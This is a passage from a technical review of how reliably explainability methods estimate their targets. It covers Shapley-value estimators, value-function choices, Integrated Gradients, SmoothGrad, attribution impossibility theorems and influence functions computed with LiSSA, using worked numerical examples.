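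A user still can't calculate a sample size from this theorem, because it doesn't specify the constant factor and finding γ exactly would require the Shapley values themselves. High confidence also requires many more samples, since the second term is proportional to 1/δ. Going from 90% to 99% confidence multiplies that term by ten, whereas the same change in the masking experiment only raised the number of runs from 150 to 265.

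In tests on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP software library. Musco and Witter tested only ensembles of decision trees because they needed exact values from TreeSHAP for comparison. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about neural networks. The proof does not strictly cover their released code, which fixes the number of sets of each size instead of drawing it at random.

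### Bounds a user could afford

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, bound the error in the values directly. For the basic version of their estimator, it is enough to run the model

n ≥ 4dDC² · ln(2/δ) / ε²

times to keep the combined error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that ε is not too large. Here C is the largest absolute value that v can take, and D is a number that stays below π² for Shapley values. Earlier proofs bounded each feature's error separately and then added up the probabilities of failure, which cost an extra factor of log d. Li and his co-authors removed it by treating the whole list of values as a single vector.

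For 60 superpixels and a model that outputs a probability, D is about 7.6 and C is 1. Achieving an error of 0.1 with 90% confidence then takes about 550,000 runs. The LIME theorem for images required 3 × 10⁴⁹ at the same settings. Subtracting 1/2 from every output leaves the Shapley values unchanged but reduces C to 1/2, which lowers the requirement to about 137,000 runs. A network that processes 1,000 masked images per second would need a little over two minutes.

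An error of 0.1 may still be too large. If 60 superpixels share an output of 1 equally, each has a value of 1/60 and the Euclidean norm of the whole list is only 0.13, so an error of 0.1 would make the explanation almost worthless. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 100 times as many runs, or about 14 million.

Subtracting 1/2 helps because the sampling error depends on how large v is. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, subtract something more informative. They fit a simpler function f, such as an ensemble of trees, to the sampled values of v and compute its Shapley values exactly. They then use sampling only for the remainder, since

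φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(f) + φᵢ(v − f)

holds for any f. To keep the estimate unbiased, they correct f only on sets that it was not fitted to. With trees as the simpler function, the error was up to 3.4 times lower than for Leverage SHAP across eight datasets, although KernelSHAP did better when samples were scarce. Adalina also learns what to subtract as it samples, and Li and colleagues prove that this lowers the mean squared error without giving up the bound's linear growth in d.

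Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that most of these estimators have the same kind of leading error. It depends only on how the method samples sets and which approximation of v it subtracts, explicitly or implicitly. KernelSHAP implicitly subtracts a fitted linear model, while unbiased KernelSHAP subtracts nothing, which helps to explain why the unbiased version was so slow. The result holds once the number of samples grows slightly faster than the number of features, so it applies at realistic sample sizes. Liu and colleagues use it to design EASE, which uses some of its runs to choose the sampling method and the approximation, and the rest to compute the estimate. In their own tests, EASE consistently had lower error than existing estimators for the same number of runs.

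### Two value functions, two answers

All these methods take v as given, and their theorems hold for any reasonable choice of it. But v has to specify what happens to hidden features, and the two most common choices can give very different explanations. The marginal value function fills in hidden features from randomly chosen rows of the data, whatever the visible features are, while the conditional value function uses only rows that match them.

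Consider the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with data in which x₂ always equals x₁. Both are 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so both have a mean of 0. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| Visible features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ in the third row, where only x₂ is visible. The marginal version draws x₁ from all the data, where its average is 0. The conditional version draws x₁ only from data rows where x₂ is 1, and x₁ is also 1 in all of them.

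With the marginal version, x₁ adds 1 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). With the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the values are (1/2, 1/2).

Both answers have consistent estimators. To estimate the third row, one can average x₁ over random rows of the data, which converges to 0, or over random rows with x₂ = 1, which converges to 1. KernelSHAP will then approach (1, 0) or (1/2, 1/2) respectively, with the same guarantee. The conditional version is harder to estimate when features take many values, because few rows match the visible features exactly. It then requires a statistical model of how the features depend on each other, and if that model is wrong, the estimates converge to values that are neither the marginal nor the conditional Shapley values.

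The argument for (1, 0) is that f never uses x₂, so changing x₂ alone could not change the output. The argument against it is that the marginal version runs the model on inputs such as (−1, 1), which never occur. In a real application, these might be 20-year-olds with 30 years of work experience, and the model's outputs for them could be arbitrary. The conditional version avoids such inputs, but it gives credit to a feature the model does not use.

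The dispute is mostly about which question to ask. The marginal version describes how the model responds to its inputs, which a developer needs to know when looking for a bug. The conditional version describes how informative each feature is about the model's output in the population the data came from. It suits a researcher who trusts the model and wants to learn about a disease from it, though it does not show which features cause the disease.

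Stating a purpose doesn't always settle the choice, however. Suppose an auditor is checking a lender's model for racial discrimination, where x₁ is the applicant's neighbourhood and x₂ is race. The auditor needs both answers, because the marginal answer of (1, 0) correctly shows that the model doesn't use race, but only the conditional answer shows that the model treats people of different races differently.

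### Exact values and irrelevant features

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that Shapley values can mislead even when they are exact and the features are independent. They constructed small classifiers in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the model's output the same, whatever values the other features take, and it is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient.

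A model with two features is enough to show the problem:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Because x₁ is 1, changing x₂ would not change the output, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. Suppose all four inputs are equally likely. The features are then independent, so the marginal and conditional value functions are the same. The average output is 1.5 with neither feature visible, 1 with only x₁ visible, 0.5 with only x₂ visible and 1 with both visible.

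Adding x₁ first lowers the average by 0.5, and adding it second raises the average by 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding x₂ first lowers the average by 1, and adding it second leaves the average unchanged, so its Shapley value is −0.5.

This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a score of zero as "this feature had no effect". The scores still have a meaning, because Shapley values average changes in the expected output, and learning that x₂ is 1 does lower the expected output from 1.5 to 0.5. Someone interested in those changes has no reason to judge importance by minimal sufficient sets. But the usual value function will give the wrong answer to a user who wants to know which features determined this particular output.

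Huang and Marques-Silva, with Olivier Létoffé, later proposed keeping Shapley's formula but changing the value function. In one version, v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. The values in the example then become 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In general, irrelevant features get 0 and relevant features get a positive value, because adding an irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, while adding a relevant feature does so for at least one set.

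The repair makes each value of v much harder to compute. One model run gives an output for one masked input, but proving that S is sufficient means ruling out every setting of the hidden features that would change the output. Random sampling can find such a setting but can't prove that none exists. The fast estimators would still converge with the new value function, but for a large network, even a single evaluation of v could be infeasible. The new value function is also very strict, since one absurd input that changes the output makes a set insufficient.

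### Models that agree on the output but not on the reasons

Even after a user has chosen a value function, the explanation of a decision may depend on which of several accurate models made it. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares SHAP attributions from four tree-based models and a logistic regression, a linear model, on 24 tabular datasets. The models' average accuracies range from 79% to 83%. Using only inputs that all five models put in the same class, the study measures how similarly two models rank the features with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

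Explanations for pairs of tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for pairs of a tree-based and a linear model. For some defendants in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, both kinds of model predicted a high risk, but prior convictions ranked first in the explanation for XGBoost, a tree-based model, and age ranked first in the one for logistic regression. Sampling error explained little of the disagreement, since repeated KernelSHAP runs on the same model had a variance of 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models, and TreeSHAP involves no sampling. Each explanation had practically converged to the value for its own model.

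A further experiment added neural networks:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that model class causes the disagreement. That fits the linear and tree-based models fairly well, but agreement between two neural networks was only slightly higher than their agreement with linear or tree-based models. The paper suggests that networks reach different solutions depending on their random starting points, and acknowledges that its theory does not cover this.

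The gap between trees and linear models may also be smaller than it looks. On average, the five models put only 68% of the test inputs in the same class, and the study didn't require them to give similar probabilities even there. They are different functions, so their attributions should differ somewhat. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. In its original form, TreeSHAP fills in hidden features partly conditionally, while KernelSHAP uses the marginal version, so some of the gap may come from the value function. When the study applied LIME to all the models on five datasets, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.08. The paper attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, but using the same method for every model could also have contributed.

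The experiment presented as the paper's clearest evidence has a different weakness. The correlation was exactly 1.000 between XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds. XGBoost makes no random choices during training with its default settings. If the experiment kept those defaults, as the main study did, it compared each model with an identical copy.

### Testing the convergence lemma

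The paper supports its conclusion with a lemma, mentioned earlier, about two tree-based models that make the same predictions on their training data. According to the lemma, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP attributions approaches 1 as the data grow. To prove this, the paper first argues that the probability that the models disagree on a new input from the same source shrinks to zero, then concludes that v(S) must become the same for both. The paper defines v(S) as a conditional average, but justifies this last step by describing v(S) as an average over the marginal distribution of the hidden features.

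The difference matters in the example where x₂ always equals x₁. Suppose one decision tree outputs 1 if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and another does the same with x₂. The two trees agree on every input that can occur, so no amount of data can distinguish them. With the marginal value function, however, the first tree's Shapley values are (1/2, 0) and the second's are (0, 1/2). The two trees therefore rank the features in opposite order, with a correlation of −1, so the lemma is false for marginal Shapley values, even within a single class of models.

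If the mean squared difference between two models' predictions shrinks to zero on the data, the difference between their attributions under the conditional value function does too, at least on average over inputs, because averaging over matching rows can't increase the mean squared difference. The same holds for the marginal value function if the mixed inputs that the method creates are at most some fixed number of times as common as they are in the data. Independent features satisfy this condition, but the features in the example don't, because the mixed input (−1, 1) never occurs in the data.

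The lemma's last step, that two lists of attributions must have the same ranking once they are nearly equal, fails in both cases. With the conditional version, both trees have Shapley values of (1/4, 1/4). Tiny differences in training could produce (0.251, 0.249) for one model and (0.249, 0.251) for the other, which again gives a correlation of −1. The rankings are certain to converge only if no two features have the same value in the limit.

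The extra condition is particularly hard to meet for images because masked pictures rarely occur in ordinary data. Two networks could therefore agree on every real photograph and still have different marginal Shapley values, and testing them on more photographs would not reveal the difference.

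## Gradient methods: exact attributions that can fail to answer the question

LIME and KernelSHAP run a model on masked inputs and compare its outputs. Gradient methods instead use the model's gradient, which gives how fast the output changes as each feature increases. The software that trains neural networks already computes gradients, so they are easy to obtain. Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path, and SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the input. Users can usually get very close to the limit of either method, but they may not be able to tell from that limit even something as simple as whether raising a feature would raise the output.

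### How Integrated Gradients works

The simplest gradient method reports the gradient at the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a one-feature model equivalent to f(x) = min(x, 1) to show how this can fail. The model's output rises with x up to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

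Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies each feature's average slope by the distance that the feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

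Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For min(x, 1) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

Integrated Gradients is complete, meaning that its attributions add up to the whole change in the output, f(x) − f(x′). Shapley values have a similar property.

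For the model f = x₁·x₂ at the input (2, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), the features at a fraction α of the way along the path are 2α and 3α. The slope for x₁ is the value of x₂, which averages 1.5 along the path. Since x₁ moves a distance of 2, its attribution is 3. The slope for x₂ is the value of x₁, which averages 1, and x₂ moves a distance of 3, so its attribution is also 3. The two attributions add up to the output of 6.

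In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over m points. If these points are the starts of m equal steps, each attribution is 3(1 − 1/m), which is 2.7 with 10 steps and 2.97 with 100. The sum of the two attributions falls short of the true change of 6 by 0.6 with 10 steps and by 0.06 with 100. Comparing this sum with the change in output is called the completeness check.

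### What the completeness check detects

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in this check equals the total error of the numerical sum. In the example, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/m. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which presents a variant of the method, reports the same rate in a test with 100 features, where doubling the number of steps roughly halved the gap.

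The number of steps needed depends on the model. Sundararajan and his co-authors suggest 20 to 300. For AlexNet, an image classifier, *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found 128 sufficient, based on a comparison with a 300-step run. Language models can need more. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) settled on 500 steps for models from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families and 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026), also on language models, used 512 steps for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

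These numbers aren't guaranteed to hold for another model, but users can test their own case with the completeness check, which takes two extra model runs. KernelSHAP has no equivalent check, because its regression forces the attributions to add up correctly however few samples it uses.

The check can miss errors that cancel out. For the model x₁² − x₂² with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the exact attributions are 1 and −1. A one-step numerical sum that uses the gradient at the baseline, which is zero, returns 0 and 0. Both attributions are wrong, but the check passes because they add up to the change in output, which is also zero.

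It is therefore safer to also check that the individual attributions have stopped changing. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) makes both checks for a related method that assigns credit to pathways through a network. With 64 steps, the errors for individual pathways, measured against a 512-step run, were at least 100 times smaller than a typical contribution.

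Completeness also requires the gradient to exist along the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that it may not exist for networks with ReLU units or max functions, whose slopes change abruptly. For max(x₁, x₂), the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) follows the line where the two features are equal, and the gradient doesn't exist anywhere on that line. The original claim that Integrated Gradients is complete for practically all networks is therefore too broad, as Bilodeau and colleagues note. Most paths only cross the points where the slope changes, and completeness still holds for them.

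### The choice of baseline

If the baseline for x₁·x₂ is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), x₁ moves only from 1 to 2, and the attributions become 1.5 and 4.5. They still add up to 6. Other baselines give even more different results:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
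| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

All four rows pass the completeness check, so the check can reveal numerical error but not a poor baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the model's output is close to zero, but the baselines in all four rows meet that condition too.

In the last row, x₁ gets zero attribution because its value is the same in the baseline and the input. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel also gets zero attribution, so a doctor would see none on the black parts of a scan even if the model relied on them.

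Practical considerations can rule out some baselines without identifying the right one. *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* applies Integrated Gradients to a network that judges whether a solution satisfies a set of constraints. The paper sets some of the baseline's inputs to 0.1 because 0 would have put the baseline exactly on the decision boundary, where gradients may be less reliable.

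Complete methods can give different attributions even with the same baseline. Sundararajan et al. give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, which is the smaller feature all along the path. Shapley values assign 1/2 to each feature, because the output stays at zero until both have changed. Sundararajan et al. write that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

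### SmoothGrad and the smoothed model

SmoothGrad makes many copies of the input with random noise added, computes the gradient at each copy and averages the results. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, this average converges to the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the original model's average output over noisy copies of x.

For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the gradient at a noisy copy of the input is 1 if the copy is below 1 and 0 if it is above. With σ = 1, a copy falls below 1 with probability 0.159, so SmoothGrad converges to 0.159. With σ = 2, it converges to 0.309. The ordinary gradient here is 0, and Integrated Gradients gave 1. Because every sampled gradient lies between 0 and 1, the sample sizes from the masking experiment also apply to SmoothGrad.

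Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove a bound for models with d features. If the length of the gradient never exceeds G, the sufficient number of copies grows with

G² · ln(d/δ) / ε²,

with ε and δ as in the masking experiment. The number of features enters only through a logarithm, whereas the LIME bounds grow with at least the seventh power of d. Like the Leverage SHAP theorem, this one leaves a constant factor unspecified.

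The same paper proves that a variant of LIME for continuous features has the same limit as SmoothGrad. This variant adds the same noise to the input and fits an unweighted linear model to the outputs. If a user runs both methods and they agree, she has good evidence that both have converged but no independent evidence that either answers her question.

Agarwal and his co-authors prove that SmoothGrad's limit is stable, in that the explanations of two inputs differ by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs. Integrated Gradients attributions can jump between nearby inputs, even when computed exactly. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0), the input (1, 1.01) gets attributions of (1, 0), while (1.01, 1) gets (0, 1). *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and The Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models* (Simpson, Millar and colleagues, 2024) bounds such jumps using the smoothness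 of the network, but the bound includes the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between inputs, which grows without limit as two inputs approach each other.

More noise makes SmoothGrad more stable but also moves its limit further from the model's own gradient. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, measured this trade-off by training two image classifiers on separate sets of 500,000 photographs and comparing their gradient maps for the same test images. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 15% of the pixel range raised the average similarity of the two maps from 0.163 to 0.227 on SSIM, a measure that is 1 for identical images. It also raised the average Jaccard index of the top 500 pixels from 0.061 to 0.122, which means the two maps shared about 109 of these pixels instead of about 57. As the noise increased, the smoothed maps differed more from the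 unsmoothed ones.

Ye and Farnia use "fidelity" to mean closeness to the unsmoothed map, which is narrower than faithfulness. A smoothed map may be more faithful if the user wants to know how the model behaves over a neighbourhood of the input. Greater stability isn't always an improvement, since two networks trained on different data may really rely on different pixels. Ye and Farnia therefore recommend less smoothing for debugging a particular network and more for discovering patterns in the data. Extreme smoothing would make any model that outputs a probability look stable, because its smoothed gradient shrinks to zero everywhere.

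### The impossibility theorems

The baseline and the noise level affect which question an attribution answers. Bilodeau and his co-authors prove a more general result about methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Together, the two properties fix the attribution of feature j in such a model as

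fⱼ(xⱼ) − the average of fⱼ over the baseline.

The expression contains the function's value at the input and at the baseline, but not its slope at the input. Suppose a lender's model depends only on income, on a scale where the applicant has an income of 1 and the baseline is 0. She wants to know whether a slightly higher income would improve her score. Here are three possible models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution of income |
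|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

Straight lines connect the values in each row. More income helps under model A and hurts under model B, yet both have an attribution of 0.3. Models A and C behave identically near the applicant but have attributions with opposite signs.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises near the input, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and then decides, possibly at random, whether to reject the null hypothesis. The test's specificity is the probability that she correctly keeps the null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability that she correctly rejects it, each for the least favourable model in the class. The main theorem is that

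specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

If the user rejects the null hypothesis with probability p when she sees an attribution of 0.3, she is right with probability 1 − p under model A and p under model B. These probabilities can't both exceed 1/2, and tossing a coin already reaches this limit. The proof follows the same pattern as this example.

The theorem covers any input, any feature and any pair of local behaviours, but it needs two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood, and the class of models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet the second assumption, but linear models don't because their slope is the same everywhere.

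The theorem concerns exact attributions, so more samples or steps cannot help. A better approximation would only bring the applicant's estimated attribution closer to 0.3, which is the correct value under both A and B.

The paper's opening example, a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials, falls outside these assumptions, because a trial either applies a criterion or drops it, while the theorem needs features with more than a few possible values. The study concluded that criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patient survival. That conclusion is unsafe even without the theorem, since the two-feature classifier discussed above has a relevant feature with a Shapley value of zero.

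### The experiments

Bilodeau and his co-authors tested whether real networks show the same problem. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and ran the network on 20 altered copies to measure how the output actually changed. They then tried to predict from the attributions whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

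SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images.

Part of this failure comes from the experiment's rule for predicting whether raising a feature would help, which treats a larger attribution as evidence that it would. If a linear model's output rises with income and the baseline is the average income, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative attribution because her income lowers her score relative to the average. Earning more would still help her. If half the applicants had below-average incomes, the rule would do no better than chance, even for this linear model. Dividing the attribution by the feature's value minus its baseline value would give the right answer.

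Consistent with this explanation, Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average as the baseline than with each feature's minimum, where the distance is never negative. The experiment is still good evidence against a common way of reading attributions, but weaker evidence that the attributions contain no useful information. The theorem is unaffected because it allows any rule for interpreting them.

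### Asking the model directly

The applicant can answer her question by running the lender's model once more with an income of 1.1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query once the task is defined.

They analyse the task of detecting whether a small change in some features can change the output. Suppose the features can increase by up to 0.05, a change of 0.01 in the output matters, and the output never changes by more than the largest change in any feature. For one feature, three evenly spaced runs are then enough to detect every change that matters. For ten features that can change together, they estimate that about 20,000 random runs would detect such a change with over 90% probability.

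That estimate is too low for the worst case, because it assumes that the model's peak lies well inside the range. If the peak is in a corner, random sampling needs about 22 million runs. An evenly spaced grid with three values per feature detects every relevant change with 3¹⁰, or 59,049, runs for 10 features, but 20 features would take about 3.5 billion runs. The method also needs a limit on how steep the model can be, and Simpson and colleagues note that the exact limit is very hard to compute for a neural network. Direct querying is therefore best for narrow questions about a few features.

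### Are the theorems only about the worst case?

The theorems show that a user needs further assumptions before relying on Integrated Gradients for questions about local behaviour. They don't show that the method is uninformative about a typical network, because they only require some pair of misleading models to exist, and training might rarely produce such models. But misleading models can be as simple as models A and B, which are each made of two straight lines.

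Bilodeau and his co-authors also consider models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and find that at x = 1 the attribution has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of them. Their calculation assumes that the baseline values average zero, but the formal statement omits this condition. With n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.9, which the statement allows, the sign is wrong less than 1% of the time. The result therefore supports the narrower conclusion that attributions are unreliable guides to local behaviour when the baseline is far from the input.

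A similar qualification applies to their claim that the plain gradient can succeed where complete and linear methods fail. In their proof, they choose the size of the neighbourhood after fixing the model. If the neighbourhood is fixed first, a model can be flat at the input and steep a short distance away, which makes its gradient at the input misleading too.

*Prospector Heads* (2024) presents an attribution method deliberately designed to be neither complete nor linear because of these theorems. This takes the method outside the theorems' scope, but it doesn't establish that the method can answer the questions that others cannot. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) extends the negative results to more methods. The paper calls an explanation informative if the explanation reduces the complexity of the set of models that could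 have produced it. It proves that gradients, which are not complete, are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that faithfulness and stability conflict when features are strongly correlated. Equally good models can then rely on different features, so a ranking that stays the same across those models must be wrong about some of them. Lean, a program that checks each logical step, verified the proof, so an error in the derivation is unlikely. Users still have to judge whether the proof's definitions fit their case.

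Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, which narrows the impossibility result. To see why such conditions help, suppose a model's slope at the input is 1 and can change by at most 5 per unit of distance. The slope must then stay positive within a distance of 0.2 on either side, so the gradient is enough to answer the applicant's question for any income between 0.8 and 1.2.

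## Influence functions: a solver that converges to the answer to another question

Unlike feature attributions, influence functions explain a model's output through its training data. If a model labels a scan "tumor", they estimate how much that output depends on each training scan. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method into machine learning from statistics, where it dates from the 1970s. The calculation uses an iterative solver with a convergence proof, but in deep networks the solver's limit often has little connection with the quantity Koh and Liang set out to estimate.

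### From retraining to a formula

The direct way to measure how much an output depends on a training example is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, training the model again and comparing the two outputs. Doing this for every image in a dataset of 1.2 million would take 1.2 million training runs. Influence functions avoid this retraining by using a calculation on the already trained model.

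Write θ for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for its loss on example z, and R(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples. Suppose that training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise R, so the gradient ∇R is zero there. Now reduce the weight of one example z by a small amount ε, where ε = 1/n would remove it completely. The gradient of the new objective must be zero at the new minimum:

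∇R(θ) − ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.

If the parameters move by only a small Δ, then ∇R changes from zero to about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. This gives HΔ ≈ ε∇L(z, θ̂), and solving for Δ requires the inverse of H:

Δ ≈ ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

To estimate how removing z changes the loss on a test input, one sets ε to 1/n and multiplies Δ by the gradient of the test loss. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the training loss is flat, because the other examples constrain the parameters only weakly there.

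For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and always predicts θ. We train it on the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4, and H is 1. The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing it changes θ by −6/5, or −1.2. The mean of the remaining numbers is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5. The estimate is 20% too small because the formula assumes a tiny change in the example's weight. With 100 examples, it would be 1% too small.

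The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached the loss's only minimum. Regularised logistic regression meets both conditions, and Koh and Liang found that the predicted changes for such a model closely matched those from retraining. Neural networks usually meet neither condition.

### How LiSSA handles the inverse

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has 10¹² entries, which is too many to store, let alone invert. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector is much cheaper and takes about as long as computing a gradient. LiSSA, an algorithm that *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016) introduced for convex optimisation, uses such products to approximate H⁻¹v for a given vector v. It starts with r₀ = v and repeats

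rⱼ = v + (I − H) rⱼ₋₁,

where I is the identity matrix. If the sequence settles on some r, then r = v + r − Hr, so Hr = v and r is the desired answer.

With one parameter and v = 1, the results depend on the curvature H as follows:

| H | First four values | Limit | True value of 1/H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1, 1.99, 2.97, 3.94 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1, −1, 3, −5 | None | 0.33 |
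| −0.1 | 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.64 | None | −10 |

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − H, so the recursion converges if H lies between 0 and 2. Convergence is slow if H is small. With H = 0.01, it takes 458 steps to get within 1% of the answer. In a network, every direction in parameter space has its own curvature, and all of these curvatures must lie between 0 and 2. The published proof requires curvatures of at most 1. *HyperINF* (2024) notes that users often assume LiSSA has converged after a reasonable number of steps, although several studies have questioned this assumption.

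If the curvature is too high for the recursion to converge, the user can scale it down and correct for the scale afterwards. Dividing a curvature of 3 by 10 gives 0.3, which is low enough, but the same division makes convergence ten times slower in flat directions. Koh and Liang treat the scale as a setting to tune until the recursion converges.

Zero or negative curvature needs a different remedy, damping, which adds a constant λ to every curvature. With H = −0.1 and λ = 0.2, the sum is 0.1, so the recursion converges to 10, but the true inverse is −10. With H = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, damping halves the limit from 100 to 50. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) states that, in general, damped LiSSA converges to (H + λI)⁻¹v, up to a known scale factor.

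LiSSA also saves time by estimating the Hessian from a random batch of examples at each step. The average over many runs can then converge even if no single run does. Suppose the estimated Hessian H is 0.2 for half the batches and 0.8 for the other half. Every run eventually fluctuates between 1.25 and 5 around an average of 2, and averaging several runs reduces the noise. But if H is 0 for five batches out of six and 3 for the sixth, the average still converges to 2 while the variance grows without limit. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) shows that LiSSA may fail to converge when the batches are too small, and explains how to choose its settings from two statistics of the curvature.

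The same paper finds that LiSSA is still feasible for large models if the damping is strong enough. Stronger damping makes the solver more reliable but moves its limit further from the undamped answer. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023) avoids damping with a variant of LiSSA that has a proven convergence rate, but the rate depends on the squared ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. If the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest, each step reduces the error by only about 0.02%.

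### Comparisons with retraining

Koh and Liang tested the method on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, examined whether this result extends to larger networks. They took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a test image, retrained the network without each one in turn, and compared the estimated and actual rankings. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss, on two image datasets. Weight decay is a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more nearly convex.

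| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The estimates were generally worse for deeper networks. Weight decay improved them for every network on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the estimates for VGG13 and ResNet18 were better without it. For a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images.

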